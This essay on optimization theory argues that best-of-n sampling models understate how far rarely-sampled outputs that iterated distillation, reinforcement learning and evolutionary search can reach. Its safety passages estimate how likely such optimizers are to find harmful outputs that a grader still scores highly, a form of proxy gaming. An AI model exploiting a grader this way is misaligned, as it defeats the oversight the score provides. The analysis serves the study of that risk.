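# Why independent-sampling models understate how far sequential and gradient-based optimization reaches into the tail

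## Best-of-n as a model of search, and what it assumes

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize the output of an AI system. It draws n candidates, scores each one, and keeps the one with the highest score. Engineers use it directly, and theorists use it as a model of search in general because it gives a quick estimate of how extreme a solution an optimizer can find. The best of n candidates should come from about the top 1/n of the distribution that produced them. By this estimate, a search with a billion evaluations should find a one-in-a-billion solution but not a one-in-a-trillion solution.

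This estimate is reassuring for AI safety. Suppose one in a trillion of a model's outputs would do harm and still get the top score from an automatic grader. The chance that at least one of n draws is such an output is at most n times the chance for a single draw, so best-of-n over a billion candidates returns a harmful output in at most a thousandth of its runs, however highly the grader scores it. Some safety proposals deliberately rely on this bound. A quantilizer, for instance, picks at random among the top few percent of actions under a trusted distribution, and *explained simply quantilizers* describes taking the best of n sampled actions as a simpler design that is almost as good.

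The bound holds for best-of-n. But developers mostly build AI systems with reinforcement learning, gradient descent, evolutionary search or repeated rounds of selection, where early results affect what is tried next. These methods can reach much further into the tail than n independent draws, though they don't always.

Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*, drew the same contrast for hiring. If half the population fails each of k independent requirements, finding one person who passes them all means testing about 2^k people. Testing ten billion people, more than are alive, would be enough for only about 33 requirements. Training has no such ceiling, because the times needed to teach independent skills add instead of multiplying. But Wentworth concedes that someone has to know how to train people in those skills.

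### Candidates, scores and policies

A policy is a model seen as a probability distribution over outputs or actions. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible responses to a given prompt. The base model is the model before the optimization in question. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, such as an answer to a mathematics problem or an agent's whole session at a computer, and each rollout receives a score.

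The proposal distribution is the distribution from which an optimizer draws its next candidates. In best-of-n, it is the base model's policy for every draw. The proxy score is the measurable quantity that the optimizer maximizes, and it may differ from what the designers want. In a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, OpenAI gives helpfulness and factual accuracy as examples of goals that people can judge only through slow, careful checking. OpenAI therefore trains a reward model to predict those judgments and optimizes the prediction.

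Tail reach is how rarely a draw from the starting distribution would be as good as the optimizer's result. If one base-model draw in a million would be that good, the tail reach is one in a million, whatever procedure found the result.

### How far n draws reach

The 1/n can be derived from each candidate's rank, which is the share of the proposal distribution that scores no higher. If ties never occur, a random draw's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws ranks below τ only if all n do, which has probability τ^n, so its average rank is n/(n+1). The best of nine draws therefore ranks at the 90th percentile on average, and the best of a billion leaves about a billionth of the distribution above it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that n/(n+1) is also a ceiling on how often the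 best-of-n output beats a single fresh draw from the base model.

This result holds for any distribution of scores. Converting the rank into a score requires a further assumption, usually that scores are normally distributed. There is then no exact formula for the expected best of n, but there are good approximations. The simplest is an upper bound of √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean (using natural logarithms), which *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a page on gwern.net, compares with a dozen finer methods. Squaring the number of draws raises this bound by only 41%. Ma and Tian (2025) give the standard correction for large n, which subtracts (log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n)) from the bound to find the centre of the distribution of the maximum. A small adjustment from centre to average then gives an expected best of about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean for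 a million draws and 6.1 for a billion.

Using a thousand times as many evaluations improves the best result by 1.2 standard deviations. Luck adds little because the best of a billion varies by only about 0.2 standard deviations from one search to the next.

The return is meagre because the normal curve has a thin tail. If the scores have a heavy tail, where extreme values are far less rare, the same thousandfold increase can raise the best score enormously, even though the rank improves by just as much as before. This difference matters to safety arguments that treat optimization as selection. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* models a proxy score as the true goal plus an independent error. In that model, hard optimization is safe when the error is light-tailed but not when it is heavy-tailed.

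### How far best-of-n moves the distribution

A second common measure of search is how much it changes the distribution of outputs, expressed as KL divergence. For a new distribution q and an old one p, the KL divergence is the average of log(q/p) over outputs drawn from q, where q/p is how many times likelier an output is under q than under p. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

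One case makes the measure easy to read. If a procedure draws from the base model until it hits some target set, then the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the set's probability, as OpenAI notes. Insisting on the top 1/n thus costs log n nats. Best-of-n is a little less strict, since for large n its winner misses the top 1/n about 37% of the time, and the divergence comes out lower, at

log n − (n − 1)/n.

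The rank τ of the best of n samples has density nτ^(n−1), so the divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log τ. The average of log τ is −1/n, so the divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is approximately log n − 1 for large n.

| Independent draws | Expected best score, if normal (standard deviations above the mean) | KL formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| One million | 4.9 | 12.8 |
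| One billion | 6.1 | 19.7 |
| One trillion | 7.1 | 26.6 |

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had quoted as an exact equality, is an upper bound, and that the true value can fall far below it. In their example, a model produces one of two outputs with equal probability, and the score favours one of them. Best-of-n returns the favoured output with probability 1 − 1/2^n, and its divergence from the base model never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The divergence is bounded because more draws don't change the result once the search has found the best available output.

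The formula is nearly exact when repeats are unlikely. If no single output has probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so the formula is accurate when n²δ is far below 1. Long free-form responses can meet this condition at moderate n, but multiple-choice answers do not.

### What the model takes for granted

The n in these results counts draws that meet three conditions. They all come from one fixed proposal distribution, they are independent, and their scores are used only to pick the best draw at the end, not to guide later draws.

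Violating these conditions helps a search when the violation comes from feedback, meaning that high scores determine where later candidates are drawn from. Feedback shifts the proposal distribution and makes later candidates depend on earlier ones. Dependence alone often shortens a search's reach, since a thousand near-copies of one candidate are worth little more than a single draw. A proposal distribution that drifts at random doesn't help either.

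Repeated rounds of selection multiply the number of candidates that a search can match. The draws within each round stay independent, but the winners of one round shape the proposal distribution of the next, so the distribution changes and feedback enters between rounds. Evolutionary search also loses independence within a round, because candidates in the same generation can inherit parts from the same parents. Gradient descent involves hardly any sampling. Each candidate is the previous one plus a small step in a direction computed from the score, so all three conditions (independent draws, a fixed distribution and no feedback) fail at every step. Reinforcement learning, as applied to language models, draws a batch of rollouts from the current policy, much as best-of-n would, and then shifts the policy toward the rollouts that scored well. Its draws can be independent within a batch, but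 the distribution changes and feedback enters between batches.

Best-of-n discards nearly all the information its scores could carry. Picking one winner out of a billion candidates takes about 30 bits, while a billion pass-or-fail scores could in principle carry up to a billion. People have also used this kind of count to argue against reinforcement learning. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, notes that a pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per rollout, however long the rollout is. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict every next word in a body of text, supplies a signal at each word. Yet reinforcement learning often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect success within a few hundred to a few thousand steps. The essay attributes this to the few bits all bearing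 on the task, and argues that the method works only where the base model already lies within relatively few bits of a solution.

The information available to a search with feedback therefore allows it to reach much further than log n, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Theory for a small case gives a similar result. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares best-of-n from an unaltered base model with training a new generator on good examples, for the task of generating strings of bits. Training did better in the realizable setting, which roughly means that the set of models the learner can choose from includes a correct one.

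### The effective number of candidates

We can compare any optimizer with independent sampling by its effective number of candidates, which is the n for which best-of-n from the starting distribution would match the optimizer's result. The independent-sampling model is adequate when this number is close to the number of candidates the optimizer scored. If a training run scores a million rollouts but its effective number is a trillion, the model understates that number by a factor of a million.

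The most direct way to estimate n is to find the probability p that one draw from the starting distribution would score at least as well as the result, and take n to be about 1/p. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed the base-two logarithm of 1/p, in bits, as a general measure of optimization. Matching the best of a million random tries is then worth 19.9 bits, the figure in *How to measure optimisation power*. Yudkowsky added that most optimizers produce results far rarer than one in a trillion, and gave the example of shuffling a book's letters until they formed a play as good as Shakespeare's.

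The measure's weakness is that p has no definite value until someone chooses a starting distribution. The play in that example is astronomically rare among shuffled letters but much less rare among a language model's outputs. *How to measure optimisation power* raises this problem by asking what counts as a random try, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* addresses it by including an explicit default distribution in the definition. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure leaves out the number of trials. That omission is useful here, because the aim is to compare the effective number with the number of trials actually made.

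Another way to estimate the equivalent n is to measure the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the base model, then solve the best-of-n formula for n. For a reasonably large divergence of D nats, n is about e^(D+1). In OpenAI's early work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and the company put the equivalent n at around 60,000.

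A third estimate suits tasks with a clear pass or fail. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of coverage. The estimate of the effective number is the k at which the base model's pass@k equals the trained model's pass@1. The guide warns that drawing exactly k attempts and checking for a success gives a noisy figure. A better method is to draw a larger number N, count the c successes, and compute 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain a success.

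Some evidence suggests that pass@k partly reflects what training can draw out of a model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally also had a higher pass@k afterwards. But averaging over problems can mislead. Suppose the base model solves half the problems 10% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time, and training brings pass@1 to 90%. The base model needs a k of about 1,600 for its pass@k to match that, and the hard half of the problems almost entirely determines this number.

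These estimates can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose a base model solves a problem half the time and training raises its success rate to 99.9%. Rarity gives an effective number of 2, because one in two of the base model's answers is correct. The KL divergence is 0.69 nats, which the formula converts to about 4. The pass@k estimate is 10, the number of attempts the base model needs to match the trained model's success rate, which the rarity estimate ignores.

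In larger cases the KL estimate tends to be too high. If a trained policy always lands in the top fraction p of the base distribution, its divergence must be at least log(1/p), and any change that does not affect the score adds to that. For example, training a model to answer in French adds many nats of divergence but need not improve its answers. A policy can even lose coverage as it moves away from the base model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) saw pass@1 rise from 26.1% to 42.5% on training problems while pass@256 fell. Equal divergence also does not imply equal quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2023) optimized a proxy reward model and tracked the score from a second "gold" model that stood in for true quality. The gold score followed a different kind of curve under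 reinforcement learning than under best-of-n.

Measuring a rarity of one in a trillion takes about a trillion base-model samples, unless one extrapolates the tail, and finding a matching k of a trillion takes just as much computation. Estimating KL divergence takes only a modest number of outputs from the trained policy, along with the probabilities that both models assign to them. Where the effective number is largest, the KL-based estimate is therefore often the only practical one, even though it tends to run high.

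## Repeated rounds of selection multiply the number of candidates

The simplest way to add feedback to best-of-n is to train the model on the winners and run best-of-n again with the trained model. This training is a form of distillation, in which a model learns to produce directly the outputs that a selection procedure would have picked. If the distillation is exact, M rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to a single round of best-of-n^M from the base model. The effective number of candidates therefore grows exponentially with the number of rounds, while the compute grows linearly.

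### Why the numbers multiply

Let F(s) be the probability that one draw from the base model scores at most s. The best of n draws then scores at most s with probability F(s)^n. Suppose distillation yields a model whose single draws follow exactly this distribution. The best of n draws from the new model scores at most s with probability (F(s)^n)^n = F(s)^(n²), the same as for the best of n² draws from the base model. Each further round raises this probability to the nth power again, so after M rounds it is F(s)^(n^M).

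The argument works for any F, including one with ties. It also applies to the outputs themselves, because selection with random tie-breaking leaves the relative probabilities of equally good outputs unchanged. For continuous scores, *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) gives n·F(s)^(n−1) as the factor by which best-of-n multiplies an output's probability. This factor never exceeds n, so M exact rounds can make an output at most n^M times as likely as it was under the base model. The safety bound for best-of-n therefore still holds with n replaced by n^M.

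Distillation accounts for all of the reduction in draws. Without it, a first-round winner takes n draws and a second-round winner takes n², so selecting in stages needs no fewer draws than a single best-of-n² selection. A distilled model produces a first-round winner in one draw.

The KL divergence from the base model also grows steadily, by about log n nats per round. KL divergence is not additive along a path, and here summing the divergences between successive models understates the divergence from the base model. In ten rounds of best-of-8, each model is 1.2 nats from the one before, which adds up to 12 nats, but the last model is 19.8 nats from the base model.

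### Ten rounds of best-of-8

Suppose each round draws 1,000 groups of eight candidates, scores all 8,000, and distils the 1,000 winners. Ten rounds take 80,000 evaluations, and the nominal effective number of candidates is 8^10, or about 1.07 billion. If base-model scores are normally distributed, the best of 80,000 independent draws averages about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, while winners of the tenth round average about 6.1.

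Even that comparison favours independent sampling, because it sets the single best of 80,000 draws against a typical tenth-round winner. The best of the 1,000 final winners is nominally the best of 1.07 trillion draws, at about 7.1 standard deviations above the mean. In the earlier example, harmful outputs get the top score and make up one in a trillion of what the base model produces. The chance that at least one appears is about one in 12 million among 80,000 independent draws, but about two in three among the 1,000 final winners after ten exact rounds.

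Statisticians use the same arithmetic to estimate the probability of rare events. Multilevel splitting, a family of methods that dates from the 1950s, sets a series of rising levels and breaks a small tail probability into a chain of conditional ones (*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, 2014). A one-in-a-billion event becomes ten steps, each with a probability of roughly one in eight. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) studies a version in which each step discards the worst few candidates and replaces them with fresh draws from the distribution above the current level. It proves that the resulting estimate is unbiased when those draws are exact. For very small probabilities, the method has a lower relative error than plain random sampling with the same amount of computation, according to *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative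 Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015). Exact resampling plays the same role there as exact distillation does here, and both are idealizations.

### Distilling best-of-n into a language model

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a training method for language models at Google DeepMind. It avoids distilling one very large best-of-N directly, because drawing samples from it takes too much computation and it magnifies errors in judging how good an output is. The weight that best-of-N gives an output depends on the output's percentile rank raised to the power N − 1. An estimate that compares an output with 16 random ones will place a 95th-percentile output at the very top 44% of the time, and so give it the weight of a top output. It should get 0.70 of that weight for N = 8 but only about 10⁻²³ of it for N = 1,024, so the error grows from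 modest to enormous.

The iterative method therefore keeps n small and repeats the selection over many rounds. It stores a copy of the policy, called the anchor, and trains the current policy to match best-of-n from the anchor. After a set number of steps, it replaces the anchor with the trained policy. The training objective mixes the two directions of KL divergence. One is equivalent to supervised training on the selected outputs, which pushes the policy to cover all of them. The other works like a policy-gradient update from reinforcement learning, with the logarithm of an output's rank as the reward, which concentrates the policy on outputs that best-of-n favours.

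In a summarization experiment, Sessa and colleagues compared one-off distillation of best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16 with iterative versions that used n = 2 and n = 4. The one-off runs levelled off, sooner for smaller N, while the iterative runs kept improving, faster for n = 4 than for n = 2. At a given KL divergence from the base model, both kinds of run reached essentially the same ranks. This matches the n^M argument, which implies that repeated small selections should lead to the same distributions as one large selection.

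The practical version, J-BOND, uses best-of-2. For each prompt it draws one sample from the policy and two from the anchor, which is a moving average of the policy. On Google's open model Gemma 7B, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model rose linearly during training. This also fits the argument, because each completed round should add a constant log n nats. Independent sampling could produce the same line only if the number of samples grew exponentially. The slope depends on how much of each round the policy learns before the anchor moves, so a straight line does not show that every round fully doubled the effective number of candidates. Google used J-BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1.

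### Where the rounds end

The effective number cannot grow forever. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proved that exact rounds of best-of-n converge to the base model restricted to its highest-scoring responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. The theorem assumes that the base model gives every possible response some probability. Repeated selection can find only responses that the base model could already produce, however rarely. If the best responses together have probability p, the effective number stops growing at about 1/p.

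A similar limit holds when the choice is noisy. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models people picking one of several generated images, with the picks becoming training data for the next model. A person chooses among K candidates with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the reward. Each round raises the average of e^r by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^r, divided by its maximum value. The variance shrinks to zero as the model converges on the highest reward the initial model could produce, so the guaranteed gains shrink too.

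Developers often limit this drift by mixing the base model back in. Yang and colleagues analysed a version in which each new model is a weighted geometric average of the best-of-n result, the current model and the base model. A parameter β controls the base model's influence. In the limit of many rounds, an output's probability is proportional to its base probability times W^(1/β), where W is the chance that the output scores at least as well as a random draw from the limiting model.

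For continuous scores, this condition determines how far the rounds can go. Suppose the limit is the best-of-m distribution. An output at base rank τ then has W = τ^m and density proportional to τ^(m−1), so m − 1 must equal m/β, which gives

m = β/(β − 1).

A pull towards the base model caps the effective number of candidates only if β is greater than 1. With β = 1.1 the number settles at 11, however many rounds follow, and with β = 1.01 it settles at 101. When β is 1 or less, no finite m satisfies the condition and the number keeps growing.

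Mixing reference data into training has a threshold similar to the one for averaging models. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extended the model of Ferbach and colleagues to raters who disagree with one another, and let a share α of each round's training data come from a fixed reference model. Without reference data the process converges, but small errors in the reward can change the outcome completely. Under strict selection, for example, if an error ranks a slightly worse output first, that output will get all the probability after enough rounds. They proved that when α exceeds 1 − 1/K, the process converges quickly to a unique result that changes little under small reward errors.

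For K = 8, this guarantee requires more than 87.5% reference data, which removes nearly all of the extra reach. Selection can multiply an output's probability by at most eight in a round, and at α = 0.9 only a tenth of the data comes from selection. If the reference is the base model, no output can then become more than 0.9/(1 − 0.8) = 4.5 times as likely as it was at the start. At α = 0.5, strict best-of-8 would still make rare top outputs about four times as likely in each round. A developer aiming for a high score would therefore choose far less reference data than the guarantee requires.

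Further rounds also may not improve what the designers care about. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with a variant of J-BOND and with their own method, which aims more directly at nearly the same limit. On MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark graded by GPT-4, the J-BOND variant's score fell from 7.86 to 7.85 to 7.78, while their method's score rose from 7.99 to 8.06 to 8.20. The differences are small, and training did not maximize the benchmark score, so the decline is not evidence that selection had stopped working.

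### What imperfect copying costs

The n^M result assumes that the model copies the winners' distribution perfectly, but a sample of 1,000 winners contains few examples from the upper tail, which matters most for later rounds. The next round of best-of-8 takes most of its winners from the top eighth of the copied distribution, where about 125 of the examples lie. The round after that depends mostly on the top 1/64, with about 16 examples, and the following one on the top 1/512, with about two. To match the n^M result, the model has to generalize, producing outputs better than any it has seen at about the right rate.

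Imperfect copying reduces the gain from repeated selection. Suppose each copy keeps only a fraction c of the probability that belongs in the far upper tail. Each round then makes rare top outputs cn times likelier instead of n times, so M rounds match about (cn)^M independent draws. If each copy loses half the tail, ten rounds of best-of-8 match about 4^10 draws, or a million instead of a billion. For the ten rounds to beat 80,000 independent draws, each copy must keep at least 39% of the tail. If each copy keeps only an eighth, copying cancels the gain from selection.

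Repeated selection can stall even when each round copies the winners' average and spread correctly. Suppose each round fits a normal curve to the winners' scores and draws the next candidates from it. This curve has a shorter upper tail than the true distribution of winners. Each round raises the average by 1.42 times the current standard deviation, then shrinks that standard deviation by 39%. The gains form a geometric series, so the average can never rise by more than about 3.7 of the original standard deviations, and this search does worse than independent sampling. The problem matters in practice because the cross-entropy method, which Dai and Du describe as a planning technique, fits normal curves to its best action sequences in much the same way.

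A search that draws 8,000 candidates once and then only resamples the winners can never find anything better than the best of those 8,000. That candidate quickly takes over, with its expected share of the winners rising from 0.1% after the first round to 0.8%, 6%, 40% and then 98% after the fifth. The average score rises each round, so the search appears to be making progress even though the top score stays the same.

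| Search | Effective number of candidates | Average result (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds of best-of-8, exact copies | 1.07 billion | 6.1 |
| Ten rounds, each copy losing half the upper tail | about 1 million | 4.9 |
| 80,000 independent draws | 80,000 | 4.3 |
| Reselection from the first 8,000 draws | 8,000 | 3.8 |
| Ten rounds with a normal curve refitted each time | about 4,000 | 3.6 |

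Small samples also reduce variety among outputs that score equally well. In theory, selection doesn't change the proportions of these outputs, but a variant with a one-in-a-thousand share of the winners' distribution is missing from a sample of 1,000 winners 37% of the time, and a model that reproduces only what it has seen cannot recover it. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) compared texts from successive generations of a model and found that they grew more alike when each generation trained on the output of earlier ones. Fresh real data slowed the loss of variety but did not stop it.

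Researchers have proposed ways to control both problems, but each reduces how far repeated selection reaches into the tail. *Recursive Meta-Distillation* (2026) compares a chain of copies, where errors can add up by a fixed amount per generation, with a scheme that ties every generation to the original teacher, where the error shrinks geometrically. But this error is the distance from the original teacher, which repeated selection is meant to increase. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes alternating between conflicting rewards from round to round. This preserves variety, but rounds that select for conflicting rewards do not compound on any single score.

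### Bits per evaluation

Best-of-n selection gains about log₂ n bits, so 80,000 independent draws gain 16.3 bits. Ten exact rounds of best-of-8 gain three bits each, or 30 in total, and use the same 80,000 evaluations when each round has 1,000 groups of eight. Better methods still have room to improve on this, because one group is enough to pick a winner and the other 999 in each round are used only to fit the model to the winners.

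In the game of twenty questions, 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2^20 objects, a little over a million, if every question splits the remaining possibilities in half. Each answer then provides one bit, and 30 such questions could single out one candidate in a billion. A player who may only guess single objects needs about half a million guesses on average to find one in a million, because nearly every answer is a predictable "no". Best-of-n resembles guessing single objects, since a typical draw late in the search only confirms that one more candidate is not the best.

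A player of twenty questions could fix all the questions in advance without losing efficiency, by numbering the objects in binary and asking for each digit. But an optimizer can usually only submit candidates and see their scores, and then adapting to earlier scores may matter a great deal.

A hypothetical lock has 30 two-way switches, and each test of a setting produces one click for every correct switch to the left of the first wrong one. Someone who adjusts the switches after each test learns at least one more of them every time, and so finds the combination within 30 tests. If all the settings must be chosen in advance, a test gives information about the last switch only when the first 29 are right, which is true of one setting in about 537 million. Three rounds of 1,024 simultaneous tests also suffice, because each round can try every arrangement of the next ten switches. This takes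 3,072 tests instead of about a billion, which is n^M for n = 1,024 tests per round and M = 3 rounds.

### When parallel tests cannot replace rounds

Computer scientists have proved similar results for less artificial problems. They count adaptive rounds. In each round, an algorithm may run many evaluations in parallel, but it must choose them all before seeing any of the round's results. Much of this work concerns submodular functions, which have diminishing returns. For example, a new sensor adds less to the total area covered when many sensors are already in place.

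Balkanski and Singer showed that the number of rounds needed to choose a limited number of items that maximize such a function grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of items. *An Optimal Approximation for Submodular Maximization under a Matroid Constraint* (2018) summarizes their result. About that many rounds are enough to guarantee nearly a third of the best possible value, and with substantially fewer rounds no algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of it. This limit holds even if the number of parallel evaluations in each round is any polynomial in the number of items, because the function has exponentially many possible inputs, as *An Exponential Speedup in Parallel Running Time for Submodular Maximization* (2018) explains.

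Later algorithms, still using a logarithmic number of rounds, raised the guarantee to almost 1 − 1/e of the best value, or about 63%, which is the most that is achievable. *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization* (2020) proves that the number of rounds must grow polynomially as the guarantee approaches that limit.

These are worst-case theorems about particular families of functions, and the number of rounds needed varies widely between problems. The same paper shows that without the limit on the number of items, a single round can come close to half the best value, or a number of rounds independent of the problem's size can exceed half. For finding the best of many options from noisy measurements, *An Exponential Speedup in Parallel Running Time* cites a result that the rounds needed for the most efficient search grow as the iterated logarithm of the number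 of options, which is at most five for any practical number of options.

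## Evolutionary search builds new candidates from selected ones

Evolutionary search repeatedly makes altered copies of the candidates it has kept, scores them, and keeps the best as parents for the next generation. A copy may have small random changes (mutation) or combine parts of several parents (recombination, or crossover).

Evolutionary search stores the winners and edits them directly, so its proposal distribution covers the candidates that mutation and recombination can make from the current survivors. Repeated best-of-n also builds on winners, but only after a model has learned to imitate them, and it gains less when the model copies the upper tail badly.

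Editing also removes a limit on repeated best-of-n, which can find only outputs that the base model could already produce. Mutation can reach any output that a chain of small changes connects to a selected candidate. For example, if every string in a starting population ended in a zero, independent draws from that population would never produce a string of all ones, but a single mutation could change the last digit to a one.

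### Counting ones in a 100-bit string

The standard test problem, OneMax, scores a bit string by its number of ones. A random 100-bit string has 50 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The best of a million random strings has about 74, and getting all 100 by chance takes about 2^100 draws, or 1.3 × 10^30.

The simplest evolutionary algorithm has a single parent. As *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) sets it out, the algorithm starts from a random string of length L and copies it, flipping each bit with probability 1/L. If the copy scores at least as well as the parent, it becomes the new parent. The expected number of evaluations before the string is all ones, according to *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), is about

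eL ln L − 1.89L + (e/2) ln L + 0.6.

For 100 bits this comes to 1,070. The best of 1,070 independent draws would have about 66 ones. The effective number of candidates is about 10^30, so the independent-sampling model understates it by a factor of about 10^27.

The L log L growth comes from adding up waiting times. Suppose k bits are still wrong. A copy is sure to improve if it flips one of those k bits and leaves all the others alone. For any particular wrong bit, this has probability (1/L)(1 − 1/L)^(L−1), which is at least 1/(eL). The chance of an improvement is therefore at least k/(eL), and the average wait is at most eL/k evaluations. About half the bits are wrong at the start, so the total is at most about

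eL × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(L/2)),

and the sum in brackets grows like log L. For 100 bits this reasoning gives about 1,220 evaluations. The true figure is lower because a copy sometimes corrects several bits at once.

Early progress is fast because each flip has a good chance of hitting a wrong bit. On average, the algorithm takes fewer than 175 evaluations to pass 74 ones, the number in the best of a million random strings. Fixing the last wrong bit takes about 270 evaluations, and fixing the last three takes nearly half of the run.

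Independent sampling has to get every part right in the same draw, so the probabilities of getting each part right multiply. A search that keeps partial progress can get the parts right one at a time, so the waiting times add instead. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins called these single-step selection, where every attempt starts from scratch, and cumulative selection, where each generation starts from the survivors of the last. Random typing produces his example, a 28-character line from *Hamlet*, about once in 10^40 attempts, but a program that repeatedly bred mutated copies of the closest match found it within a few dozen generations. Dawkins warned that the example is a misleading model of evolution, which has no distant target. An optimizer does have a fixed score to raise, although few real scores rise with every correct part, and some offer no gradual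 path to a high score.

Flipping exactly one random bit each time reduces the thousand evaluations to about 450, by the formula in *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* (2019). But *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011) proves that no algorithm relying only on independent bit flips can do much better than eL ln L on long strings, so a larger population doesn't help on this problem unless the algorithm does something besides mutate.

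Recombination can help evolutionary search. The algorithm in *A Tight Runtime Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on OneMax* (2015) mutates more heavily, flipping about λ bits per copy. It then crosses the best of several mutants with the parent, taking each bit from the mutant with probability 1/λ and otherwise from the parent. Flipping more bits finds more improvements, and crossing can keep some of them while discarding most of the harmful changes. With a suitable λ, the number of evaluations grows no faster than L√(log L).

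The same paper mentions an algorithm that has a running time of one because it outputs the string of all ones. These running times therefore describe searches that start without knowledge of the answer.

### Recombination and the breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders predict the gain from one generation of selection with the breeder's equation, which Leng (1961), in *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*, writes as

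R = iσh².

R is the rise in the trait's average from one generation to the next, and σ is the trait's standard deviation. The selection intensity i is how many standard deviations the chosen parents average above the population. It is about 0.8 if breeders keep the top half and 1.4 if they keep the top fifth. The heritability h² is the share of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit.

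The equation also works for bit strings. Suppose a large population of random 100-bit strings keeps the half with the most ones in each generation, and each child takes every bit from a separately chosen survivor. The children inherit the survivors' full advantage, so h² is 1 and the average rises by 0.8 × 5 = 4 ones in the first generation. When a share p of all bits are ones, the standard deviation is √(100p(1 − p)), which shrinks as ones become common. Starting from p = 1/2, the equation predicts nearly all ones after about 20 generations, or roughly 2√L for strings of length L. Ordinary two-parent mating takes about 25 generations because it mixes the bits less thoroughly.

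The same selection improves candidates much less when the survivors are only copied. Twenty rounds of keeping the best half and copying it exactly match the best of 2^20 draws (about a million), which has about 74 ones.

The difference comes from the spread. Keeping the best half of a normal distribution cuts its variance by 64%. Some of the lost variance is only hidden, because a survivor with few ones in one part of the string tends to have many elsewhere. Mixing bits from different survivors breaks up this pattern and produces children that combine the good parts of several parents. The n^M limit on repeated best-of-n assumes that new candidates follow the winners' distribution, so it doesn't apply when recombination gives the children a wider one.

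In this example, recombination takes fewer rounds but more evaluations than the single-parent search. Even with 200 children per generation, 20 generations take 4,000 evaluations, compared with 1,070 for the single parent. But an engineer can score a whole generation at once, while the single-parent search has to run its evaluations one after another.

### How much information selection can add per generation

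Biologists have long disagreed about how fast selection can accumulate information. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura put the maximum at about one bit in the time a population takes to double. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) defends a similar limit from an earlier paper. Under that limit, if each mating pair has N offspring, a species gains at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run. The calculation is the same as for best-of-n, since on average two of the N offspring replace their parents.

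The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999, using a model in which fitness is the number of ones in the genome. The population gained up to about one bit per generation with mutation alone, but on the order of √G bits with recombination, where G is the length of the genome. Worden points out that this would be about 10,000 bits per generation for a genome of 100 million bits.

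MacKay counted correct bits, not rarity. Raising the average from 50 to 54 ones adds four correct bits but shifts the distribution by less than half a bit of KL divergence. The two measures agree over a full run, because a string of all ones counts as 100 bits on both. Reaching it in 20 generations averages five bits per generation, whereas keeping the best half and copying it exactly would add only one.

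Worden's main objection is that fitness in living things is not a sum. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every enzyme in it, so fitness is at least a product of many terms, and one zero makes the whole product zero. The zeros are a serious problem, but a product of positive terms is not, because its logarithm is a sum and selection that depends only on rank gives the same result for both. Whether MacKay's fast rate applies to an optimizer therefore depends on whether the parts of a solution can improve the score separately.

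Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measure information as the KL divergence, in bits, between what evolves under selection and what would evolve without it. In one generation this can rise by at most

k × N × C,

where N is the population size and k is the number of parents that selection picks for each offspring, one or two. C is the KL divergence between choosing parents by fitness and choosing them at random. If only the top half reproduce, C is one bit, so a sexual population of 200 could gain up to 400 bits per generation.

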